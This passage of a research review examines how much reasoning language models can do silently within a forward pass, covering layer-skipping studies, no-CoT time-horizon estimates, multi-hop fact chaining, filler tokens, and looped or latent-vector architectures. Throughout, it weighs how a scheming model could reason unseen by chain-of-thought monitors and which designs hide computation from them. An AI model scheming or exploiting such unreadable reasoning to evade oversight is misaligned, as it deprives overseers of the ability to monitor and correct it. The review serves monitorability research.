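In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Llama 3.1 70B therefore seems to make little use of conclusions from the upper layers at earlier tokens when it processes later ones, although it could in principle.

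The upper layers mostly adjust probabilities. When the researchers converted the vector halfway up the stack directly into a prediction, that prediction differed a lot from the model's final one. From about the middle onwards, the predictions came steadily closer to the final one.

To test whether extra layers allow new kinds of computation, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of 28 corresponded roughly to layer 24 of 48. The deeper model therefore seems to do similar work in smaller steps. If it had added new steps after the smaller model's, its first 28 layers should have matched best and the remaining 20 should have been hard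 to predict.

A linear map can miss a small but important difference because its error is measured over the whole vector. Csordás and colleagues also found that, across 132 open base models, deeper ones scored higher even after controlling for other factors related to scale.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model reasoned step by step through its layers, problems with more steps should make later layers more influential. Csordás and colleagues tested this on maths problems of different difficulty levels and questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 examples of each. They averaged the positions of the influential layers, weighted by influence. The average did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

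They also erased individual tokens partway through the model, replacing their vectors with an uninformative average, to see how long the model needs each token. In a calculation with several steps, it should need the numbers for the last step longest. But in their arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all after that.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures puts the effective depth at the point where layers switch from mostly removing information to mostly strengthening it:

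| Model | Total layers | Everyday text | Grade-school maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

The models used barely more layers on competition problems than on simple text completion. The R1-distilled models, which learned to write long chains of thought from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, used no more layers than the models they were fine-tuned from. They apparently became better at reasoning by writing more, without computing more deeply on each token. This isn't surprising, since they were trained on examples of written reasoning, and nothing in that training particularly encouraged reasoning within a forward pass.

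Hu and colleagues emphasise that the effective share of the layers stays roughly constant as models grow. For silent reasoning, the number of effective layers matters more, and it rose from about 30 in the 48-layer model to 46 in the 64-layer model. If effective depth measures usable serial steps, a deeper model has more of them.

But it may not measure them very well. The researchers also measured the layer at which the model's five most likely next tokens begin to overlap with its final five, and by that measure Qwen2.5-32B uses about 60 of its 64 layers. A third measure gave one small model an effective depth of 1 on grade-school maths and 24 on competition maths. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

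Both groups also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which are easy to predict. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) by using questions with one-token answers. They gave models short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related, which required following a chain of two to ten family relations. In several of the larger models (7 to 14 billion parameters), the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

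Curth and colleagues also traced how information travelled from the story to the final token. On longer chains, the models generally started combining it in earlier layers and spread the work over more of them. So the models adapt somewhat, though the researchers call the evidence limited. The adaptation evidently doesn't fully compensate for the extra steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that, in three open models, accuracy without written steps still falls as the number of steps rises.

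These findings may not apply to a model working as an agent. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* finds that models use their layers differently on research, coding and data-processing tasks than on single questions. A schemer would probably be doing that kind of agentic work, so tests on isolated maths problems may misrepresent its silent reasoning.

### Removing layers, and averaging over them

If the upper layers mostly make small adjustments, a developer should be able to delete some of them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a block of neighbouring layers that changed the model's internal vectors very little, then repaired the damage with a little further training. For some open-weight models, they could remove up to half the layers before scores on common question-answering benchmarks fell much.

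Csordás and colleagues point out that maths is an exception to this, and that other studies of skipping or swapping layers found the same. Recalling a fact may take only a few layers, while the later steps of a calculation need the results of earlier ones. This makes it harder to treat the upper layers as spare capacity, because a model that used them for scheming would probably get worse at the kind of task that developers test most closely.

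Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for why models can lose so many layers and still benefit from having them. They consider three ways a model might use its depth:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds a new level of abstraction on the one below.
- In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path towards the answer, and more layers allow smaller and more accurate steps.
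- In ensemble averaging, many layers make noisy estimates of much the same correction, and the errors partly cancel.

In Pythia-410m, a small open model, 99.6% of tokens received small updates of similar size throughout the middle layers, whereas compositional assembly would let a model finish early on easy tokens. Most of the remaining tokens seemed to be the first tokens of documents. Across the Pythia models, the average update size was also inversely proportional to the number of layers.

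To see how the loss depends on depth, they fitted a formula to about 200 of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla study:

loss = *a* / width^0.98 + *b* / layers^1.2 + *c* / data^0.30 + a constant

The uncertainty on the depth exponent is 0.3, so the result is compatible with an exponent of 1, which would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Averaging across layers would give this exponent. If *L* layers make independent errors, the error in their average shrinks as 1/√*L*. Near the best solution, this part of the loss grows with the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/*L*.

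Smooth steps can predict the same curve as averaging if training stops too early, so Liu and colleagues compared the two explanations in small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers were identical, which makes the network's path smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 as training went on. When the layers were unrelated, the exponent stayed near 1, and the small networks' internal updates looked like those in language models. The researchers therefore favour averaging, though they can't rule out another mechanism that would produce the same pattern.

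If the exponents for width and depth are both about 1, a dense model should keep the same ratio of width to depth as it grows. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) makes a similar prediction and finds that GPT-3 and two other model families are close to the predicted ratio. The depth of open-weight models has grown a little more slowly than a constant ratio would require, but much faster than Levine and colleagues' logarithmic rule implies.

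Averaging would make scheming harder for a model that needs a long chain of reasoning, because 80 layers making similar corrections don't perform 80 successive steps. But Liu and colleagues fitted a loss averaged over all tokens, which would barely change if a model reasoned in many steps on only a few of them. They also allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of similar layers act in sequence. When they traced how a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle, and a later group selected Seattle. If adding layers mainly makes such groups larger, a deeper model performs each step more reliably but doesn't perform many more steps.

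### Spare capacity, or a limit of training

One interpretation of these findings is that large models already have most of the layers they need for serial reasoning, and that a change in training could make them use those layers for it without any change to the published design. Several results support this. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths, the models used later layers for later steps of a problem. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answers and not the questions, whose wording is often unpredictable. Curth and colleagues also found clearer signs of adaptation after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories.

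According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, models that start shallow and gain middle layers during training use their depth more effectively than models that have all their layers from the start. Earlier work found that growing models this way could also improve their reasoning.

The other interpretation is that gradient training, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time, doesn't easily build long serial computations. A chain of four lookups is useless until all four work, so learning three of them helps little unless some other task rewards it. This would explain why Yao and colleagues needed a hundred times as many questions for four hops as for two, and why starting with shorter chains helped so much. It also fits the toy experiment, where the models never found the efficient method. Fine-tuning may not fix this, since Csordás and colleagues found that it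 mostly failed to make a Llama model use more depth for later steps.

The problem also occurs outside language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models with several different training objectives and found that a subset of layers often contributed most of the useful computation. This points towards the architecture or the training method as a cause, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that changing the residual connections made late layers more useful. The results from maths models that didn't have to predict their questions suggest that the choice of objective still makes some difference.

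The second interpretation seems to describe ordinary training better, while the first describes what a developer might achieve by trying. A schemer couldn't count on anyone giving it easier scheming problems first. It could still benefit from short chains that training on ordinary text rewards for other reasons, such as working out what a character in a story believes or what an examiner wants. Joining a few of these chains is a much smaller task than learning a long plan from scratch.

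Using the spare layers would also make the model worse at other things. The upper layers that a schemer would take over currently improve the model's predictions, and Curth and colleagues saw the strongest adaptation in models whose fine-tuning did not preserve their general language abilities. But a developer that rewarded correct answers with little or no written reasoning might accept that loss to get faster answers. The model could then do more reasoning without writing it down, using the same number of layers.

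## Tests of models that answer without written reasoning

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can test those companies' leading models by asking a hard question and making the model answer at once, even though they can't skip the model's layers or even count them. If the model answers correctly, it must have worked out the whole solution before producing the first token of its reply. Researchers call this no-CoT ability, because the model works without a chain of thought.

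### Turning silent answers into a time horizon

A tester first has to stop the model from reasoning in text, since most current models write reasoning tokens before they reply. The developer's interface often has a setting that reduces these tokens or turns them off, and it reports how many the model used. If there is no such setting, testers can sometimes write the start of the reply themselves, such as "Answer:", so that the next token has to be the answer. They then mark any reply that contains reasoning as wrong. This method is not fully reliable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off, and there is a small chance that it sometimes reasons without the interface reporting it.

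The answer also has to be short, because a model that is allowed to write a paragraph gets a new forward pass with every token and can use its earlier sentences as notes. The strictest tests allow only one token, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

A score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so researchers convert scores into human working time. They estimate how long a person would need for each question, then fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on quick questions to near zero on slow ones:

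success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to answer a question, and *s* sets how steeply the success rate falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's no-CoT time horizon. A horizon of three minutes means the model solves about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model takes to answer.

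Gould and colleagues measured this for models going back to 2019 in *Think Fast* (June 2026). Their tests range from school exams and logic puzzles to code and questions about scheming. They weight every benchmark equally and correct the scores for lucky guesses. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 they found a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is wide partly because a model can be good at one kind of question and poor at another, so the result depends on which benchmarks are included. The human times are also uncertain.

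The horizon doubled about once a year up to April 2026. Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### GPT-6 Astra and the invented zeros

A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports September 2026 tests of a newer OpenAI model on 31 benchmarks with short answers and six that allow longer ones. The team prompted Astra to give the final answer as its first token, without planning or checking anything. The interface counted no reasoning tokens.

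Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, fifty times GPT-5.5's. But Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks in the full suite, which has few long tasks, so the fitted curve is almost flat, with a steepness *s* of only 0.276. At that value, making a task ten times longer cuts the odds of success by slightly less than half, and the curve predicts that Astra would solve 27% of problems that take a person 96 hours. Where the curve crosses 50%, a change of five percentage points in the success rate changes the horizon by a factor of two.

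To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They believe the true value lies in that range, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

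One reader objected that the assumed zeros don't follow from the data. The fitted curve predicts a fair amount of success on long tasks, so the reader asked what other evidence the assumption rests on. Another reader thought Astra might well solve 60% of tasks that take two to four hours. On that view, the upper end of the interval mostly restates the assumption, and one can say at most that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes.

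The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative either when a model has nearly perfect scores on so many tasks. They repeated the post's argument for the zeros, which is that a fuller suite would surely contain some long tasks that Astra can't do at all, since it already fails most sudoku and kenken puzzles, and those take people much less time. They also showed that the estimate depends on the assumption, with three imaginary benchmarks at 4, 8 and 16 hours giving 43 minutes and a single one at 32 hours giving 1.6 hours.

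The objection holds for the upper end. The researchers chose ten zeros to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, but another number would have been as reasonable. Even with the zeros included, the fitted curve predicts 26% success at two hours, where the imaginary benchmark's score is zero, so an S-shaped curve doesn't describe these scores well. The lower end is better supported. Leaving out every benchmark on which Astra's performance doesn't vary gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably an underestimate of the horizon because it excludes Astra's best results.

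The zeros only raise Astra's time horizon at an 80% success rate from one minute to a minute and a half. This may be the more relevant figure for a schemer, since one bad decision could expose it.

Astra's interval lies almost entirely inside GPT-5.5's, so the horizons alone are weak evidence of progress. However, much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks, and a different choice would shift both models' figures together. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence because both models answered the same questions.

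### Big gains in mathematics, small ones in sudoku

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The gains were very uneven:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon on this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% | Too easy to measure |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 min |
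| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 min |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64% | 89% | Too uncertain |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min |
| Tower of London (planning) | 37% | 70% | 17 s |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 s |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min |
| Kenken (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 s |
| Scheming questions with numeric answers | 68% | 92% | Too easy to measure |

The researchers used a different prompt for Astra, which helped to bring out immediate answers, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. They doubt that it affects the comparison much, and it seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

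The researchers count n-hop lookup among the tasks that need serial reasoning, and Astra followed up to ten hops without a mistake. But a perfect score requires little depth, because the doubling method from Sanford and colleagues' lookup task can follow ten hops in only five layers. GPT-5.5 almost certainly has more than five layers and still scored 63%, so it was probably limited by what it had learned to do with its layers.

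Sudoku steps can't be merged in pairs the way simple lookups can, because each number filled in narrows the choices elsewhere and most deductions combine several earlier ones. Kenken adds arithmetic to the same kind of grid. Astra improved by only 6 points on Sudoku and 12 on Kenken. Chess puzzles may require less looking ahead than they seem to, because strong players recognise many of the positions, and a model trained on enough chess can presumably do that too.

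The Tower of London result doesn't fit this pattern as well. In this test, which psychologists use to study planning, the player moves balls between pegs to reach a given arrangement in few moves. Astra solved 70% of these puzzles, nearly twice GPT-5.5's share. But its horizon on them is 17 seconds, so it can complete only short plans.

Of the two benchmarks on strategic scheming, the one with numeric answers has 106 questions and, like the other short-answer tasks, tests a single forward pass. Astra scored 92%, which suggests that it can do a fair amount of strategic reasoning without writing it out. But the score is sensitive to the format, since accuracy fell by 14 points when the researchers put ten meaningless tokens after each question. The benchmark also gives the model nothing else to do, whereas a scheming model would need to reason about its situation while doing the work its users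 asked for.

On the open-ended version, GPT-5.5 scored 36% and Astra 85%. This is the larger gain, but it provides little evidence about how much strategic reasoning a model can do in one forward pass, because the model writes its answer over many tokens and can build on what it has written. The programming contest problems have the same limitation, since a model without reasoning tokens can still work out its approach as it writes the code.

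### Counting to 500 before answering

Adding meaningless tokens to a prompt usually makes a model's immediate answers more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after each problem raised its accuracy to 51%. A row of dots, placeholder Latin, or several repetitions of the problem worked about as well. Changing how the prompt explained the extra tokens made almost no difference, so the model doesn't seem to have taken them as a hint to try harder.

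Filler tokens give a model more room to work in parallel. Every filler token after a question has access to the whole question, while only the last few tokens of the question itself do. The model can use each filler token's vector for a different part of the calculation, then collect the results with attention when it answers. Like any other addition to the prompt, filler tokens hardly change the longest chain of steps the model can carry out.

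Models released before 2024 didn't benefit from filler, and Astra benefits a great deal. The table shows how many percentage points different amounts of it added to the scores:

| Benchmark | Score without filler | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
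| Scheming, numeric | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

In mathematics, Astra failed 22.9% of the problems without filler and 10.5% with 500 filler tokens. More than half of its failures weren't due to a lack of layers, since the same layers were enough when it had filler tokens. Adding more filler stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tokens. The remaining problems may need longer chains of steps or knowledge that Astra doesn't have.

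The drop on the scheming questions is puzzling because extra tokens shouldn't make a question harder. The drop is clearest with up to 100 tokens and might be due to chance with 500. The most likely cause is that the unusual format disrupts the model's processing, but nobody has tested this.

These results are also relevant to the spare capacity in easy tokens, because they are evidence that recent models can use otherwise idle tokens for parallel work, at least when the prompt states the problem. A scheming model would have to start such work unprompted, while the tokens were about a different subject.

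### Chaining remembered facts

Because filler adds no depth, the limits of depth should show most clearly in questions whose steps have to happen in order. For example, to answer which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, the model has to recall the age before it can look up the element.

Early tests gave mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text, since a model could have memorised the connection. The best models combined two facts without written reasoning on 80% of questions whose intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of those where it was a year.

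*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models that had been fine-tuned on invented facts. The models could recall each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without written reasoning. They succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when the model had learned one of them in its original training.

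Such chains are hard to complete in a single pass because of where the model stores its facts. If the second fact is stored in layer 20 and the model doesn't finish recalling the first until layer 30, it has already passed the layer it needs. Trying to force the model to store the facts in the right order didn't help, so order can't be the only obstacle. Something about ordinary pre-training, perhaps the many contexts in which the same fact appears, seems to make facts easier to combine.

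Later tests used well-known facts about elements, award winners and US states, and chose questions for which guessing the commonest answer would be right less than 5% of the time:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini include the benefit of counting to 300 after the question. Without the counting, Gemini got 46% and 18%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

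Unreliable recall doesn't fully explain the decline. If Gemini recalled each fact independently 77% of the time, it would score 60% on two hops, as it did, then 46% on three and 36% on four. It actually scored 34% on three hops and close to zero on four. The longer questions may involve more obscure facts, but the drop at four hops looks more like a model running out of usable steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two and three hops perfectly, and four hops more than 75% of the time, when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated both the question and the tables. Recalling facts from the parameters therefore seems to use much more of a forward pass than finding them in the prompt.

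Astra gets further. In one informal comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the tester made up 24 questions, many of them new enough that neither model could have seen the answers in training. The most useful ones form a series. The shortest version starts from Belgrade. The model has to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version puts one more step in front:

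| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These figures come from only 20 to 50 attempts at each question, but the last row is still informative. Adding Einstein's birthplace to the chain cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though the fact is well known. A model can evidently know every fact in a chain and still fail to reach the final answer.

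Yao and colleagues' small transformers needed about one more layer for each extra hop. At that rate, a large model with 60 layers could chain dozens of facts, but Astra struggles with six hops and Gemini 3 Pro with four. General-purpose models seem to need roughly ten or more layers for each fact they recall, or else they can use only part of their depth to chain facts.

### Perplexity and architecture

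Developers don't usually train models to answer without written reasoning, so it isn't obvious why models keep getting better at it. One influence is pre-training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers often report a pre-trained model's loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is lower for better models. A loss of 2.7, typical of the small models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, is a perplexity of about 15, which can be read as the model choosing between about 15 equally likely tokens.

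OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pre-training are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI treats this ability and this control as imperfect indicators of how well a monitor can follow a model, and concludes from both that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

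The link with perplexity makes sense because a model can't write notes during pre-training. If a textbook states a problem and then its solution, the model has to predict the first token of the solution in the forward pass that follows the problem. Anything it can work out without writing it down lowers its loss.

In the December LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that this relationship holds consistently. The post calls for every leading company to publish its models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. It also argues that architecture can raise no-CoT ability beyond what perplexity predicts, and gives Astra as a possible example because the model reportedly runs some of its layers more than once.

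Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that on one benchmark Astra scores about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend line fitted to earlier models. OpenAI's own line includes Astra, which makes the model look closer to the trend. The summary also gives a horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) for an internal OpenAI model. An automated summary is a weak source for exact numbers, but a large jump on that benchmark would be consistent with Astra's results on the *Think Fast* suite.

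If perplexity drives most of the improvement, models can get better at silent reasoning without becoming deeper. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depends only weakly on a network's shape, and developers have been adding experts and data, which also lower loss, much faster than they have been adding layers. However, a correlation between perplexity and silent reasoning ability can't prove that perplexity drives the improvement, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

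### Better knowledge, better use of layers, or more steps

Greater knowledge probably accounts for part of the gains. Astra's score of 89% on advanced science questions, up from GPT-5.5's 64%, may depend a lot on knowing facts and formulas. More reliable recall also lets a model complete longer chains of steps. If each of five steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 17% of the time. At 90% per step, the chain succeeds 59% of the time, with no extra layers. But knowledge can't explain why Astra does so much worse when a question adds Einstein's birthplace. It also seems unlikely to explain the gain on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle follows a new rule, unless Astra had seen some of the public puzzles in training.

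Models have probably also learned to do more with each layer. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten two-hop questions right, whereas Astra solved a five-step chain in most of its attempts. By OpenAI's account, its frontier models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4, and doubling the depth wouldn't produce that improvement if both models used their layers equally well. GPT-4 must have left much of its depth unused on such questions, which fits what Csordás and colleagues found in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models also gain from filler, which older models couldn't exploit, and this is another sign that training has improved how models use the computation available to them.

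Extra serial steps are the hardest of these causes to isolate from outside. Running the same layers again would add steps and also let a model return to facts stored in early layers after it had worked out what to look for. That could make each added step more useful for recall than a step in an ordinary stack. OpenAI reportedly attributes Astra's improvement to greater intelligence and not to its architecture, but that explanation doesn't identify the mechanism that carries out the additional lookups inside the forward pass. A cleaner comparison would test models with the same perplexity but different depths on chains of facts that all of them know.

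A time horizon in minutes doesn't reliably show how many serial steps a task requires. A person who spends 20 minutes on a competition problem uses much of that time doing arithmetic, remembering formulas and trying approaches that fail. A model can recall a formula at once and try several approaches in parallel. Someone who knew the facts could answer the questions about Belgrade and the Danube in less than two minutes, but Astra fails the longest of them four times out of five. So a scheming model with Astra's abilities might, without writing out its reasoning, make a judgement that takes a person a quarter of an hour, if most of the work is recognition, and still fail at a two-minute plan in which every step depends on the one before.

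## Designs that add serial steps without adding layers

A developer can add serial steps between written tokens without adding layers. The model can run its existing layers several times before it writes a token. It can also pass its internal vectors to the next token, so that the computation continues there without first being converted into a word. Depending on the design, the hidden chain of steps may become twice as long or thousands of times as long.

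### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends a token's vector through a block of layers, then sends the result through the same block again. If the model has *L* layers and runs *m* of them *r* times, then

layers per token = *L* + (*r* − 1) × *m*

When the whole stack repeats, *m* equals *L* and the depth is *r* × *L*.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers read the input, four form the repeated block, and two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2), slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B has. On every loop, the block receives the output of the first two layers along with its own previous result, or a random vector on the first loop, which keeps the repeated computation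 stable.

The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging 32, so the model learned to work with few loops or many. To save memory, gradients were backpropagated through only the last eight loops, so the early loops of a long run got no direct training signal to produce results useful to the later ones.

According to Raschka, Huginn's scores on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on grade-school maths and programming benefited from more. The repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters, so running it 32 times takes as much computation as 48 billion parameters' worth of ordinary layers, although its weights only need to be stored once.

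Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, scaled the idea up to 7.7 trillion training tokens with two models called Ouro, which run their whole stack of layers four times. The larger model has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so each token passes through 192 layers in sequence. It matched ordinary models with 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so the model saves memory but not computation.

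In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual information per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. This fits the idea that a second pass lets a model go back to facts stored in its early layers.

Ouro also has a gate that estimates after each loop whether to stop. Training tends to push every token to the last loop, because the loops used most get the most training and improve the most. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards using a range of loop counts. However, Raschka points out that the released software runs all four passes before the gate selects an output, so easy tokens take as long as hard ones.

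*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report from a lab at the Chinese company Boss Zhipin, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. In the lab's tests, more passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Training with the loop from the start worked better than adding it to a finished model. The model beat Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on a range of agent tasks, but the lab had also improved its training data and methods, so how much the loop contributed is unknown.

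### Whether a second loop beats more parameters

Running a block of layers again takes as much computation as adding the same number of new layers, but new layers can also store new knowledge. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a developer with *N* times the computation has usually done better with *N* times the parameters than with *N* loops. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and others, cites a measurement by Schwethelm and colleagues in which running a block *r* times was worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. By that rule, two loops are worth about 1.4 blocks, four about 1.9, and Huginn's 32 about 4.9.

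In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can add parameters without adding computation. In one SMELT model, the middle six of 12 layers run twice, so each token passes through 18 layers, counting repeats. To offset the extra computation, the researchers reduced the width from 1,280 to 1,056. They raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the total parameters, and adjusted the attention heads so that the model stored about as much per token as before.

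With all three budgets matched in this way, looped models reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training computation, in tests of up to 54 billion parameters. Two loops worked better than three or four. Gao and colleagues also chose two loops, for models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, of which at most 2 billion were active. A developer can therefore get 50% more depth per token and a slightly better model within the same budgets. This gives developers a commercial reason to increase depth, which they have lacked with ordinary transformers.

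The second pass may not add many new steps of reasoning, though. In the SMELT models, it mostly used the same experts and attended to the same tokens as the first pass. Its updates to the residual stream were larger but pointed in similar directions. It seems to strengthen an earlier result more than work out the next one, but these are averages over all tokens, and the second pass could still do something new on a few of them.

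Each loop also makes the user wait for another full run through the block, and standard software stores separate attention results for every loop, which takes more memory (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled Nanbeige's peak attention memory.

The delay is partly avoidable. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) examines a design in which the second loop on the current token starts from the first loop's result on the previous token. The second loop doesn't have to wait for the first loop on the same token, so both can run at once. The hidden chain is still *r* loops long, but it spans *r* tokens, so adding loops need hardly increase the latency per token. If this works in large models, latency will be little reason to limit the number of loops.

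### When loops share their stored attention states

In an ordinary looped model, each loop stores its own attention results for later tokens, and the first loop on a new token reads only what the first loop stored for earlier tokens. Information can move from early loops to late ones but not back, so the depth stays at *r* × *L*, apart from the small growth that attention adds in any transformer.

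Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version that saves memory by letting loops share storage. Suppose a model runs ten loops but has room to store the results of only five. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites loop 2, and so on. The next token's first loop therefore reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop. Further computation builds on that result through the token's own sixth loop, and the token after that reads the new result.

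Each token in this example lengthens the hidden chain by five loops, and none of that chain has to go through the text. With *c* storage slots, where *r* is a multiple of *c*,

hidden depth ≈ (*r* − *c*) × *m* × number of tokens

With Huginn's four-layer block, ten loops and five slots would add 20 layers per token, or 20,000 over a 1,000-token answer, even if the written tokens were all filler. Sheffield and colleagues likewise count this design's depth as growing linearly with the length of the text.

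Sharing is harmless when later loops reuse what the first loop stored without replacing it, because no result flows back. The number of loops per token is therefore not enough to work out a model's hidden depth. Nanbeige's developers tried a shared store, which halved the memory but gave consistently smaller gains, and they released the model without it.

### Carrying a thought forward as a vector

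Models can also skip the words and keep reasoning. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a method called COCONUT, from researchers at Meta. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* has the model take the vector from its last layer and feed it straight into the first layer as the next input, instead of choosing a token. After some number of these steps, it goes back to writing text. One vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore several paths through a problem before committing to one. With *s* latent steps,

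hidden depth = *s* × *L*

According to *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), the original COCONUT experiments used GPT-2, a small model, on two sets of logic problems and taught latent reasoning in up to six stages. Each stage replaced one more written step in the training examples with a vector, starting from the beginning of the solution. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* applies the same procedure to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The original COCONUT paper left pre-training with the method to future work. One obstacle is that each vector depends on the one before, so training has to compute them in order, whereas it can process all the tokens of ordinary text at once.

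Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way around most of this. Their model writes a token at every step as usual, but the next step receives the last layer's vector as well as the token:

next input = (*A* × last vector) ⊙ σ(*B* × token embedding)

Here *A* and *B* are learned matrices, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The vector supplies the content, and the token filters it.

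Wang, Cai and colleagues stress that this lets each step pass more information back to the first layer but doesn't lengthen the total chain of computation, since written tokens already link an ordinary model's passes. This matters a great deal for a monitor, because the chain no longer has to go through anything readable.

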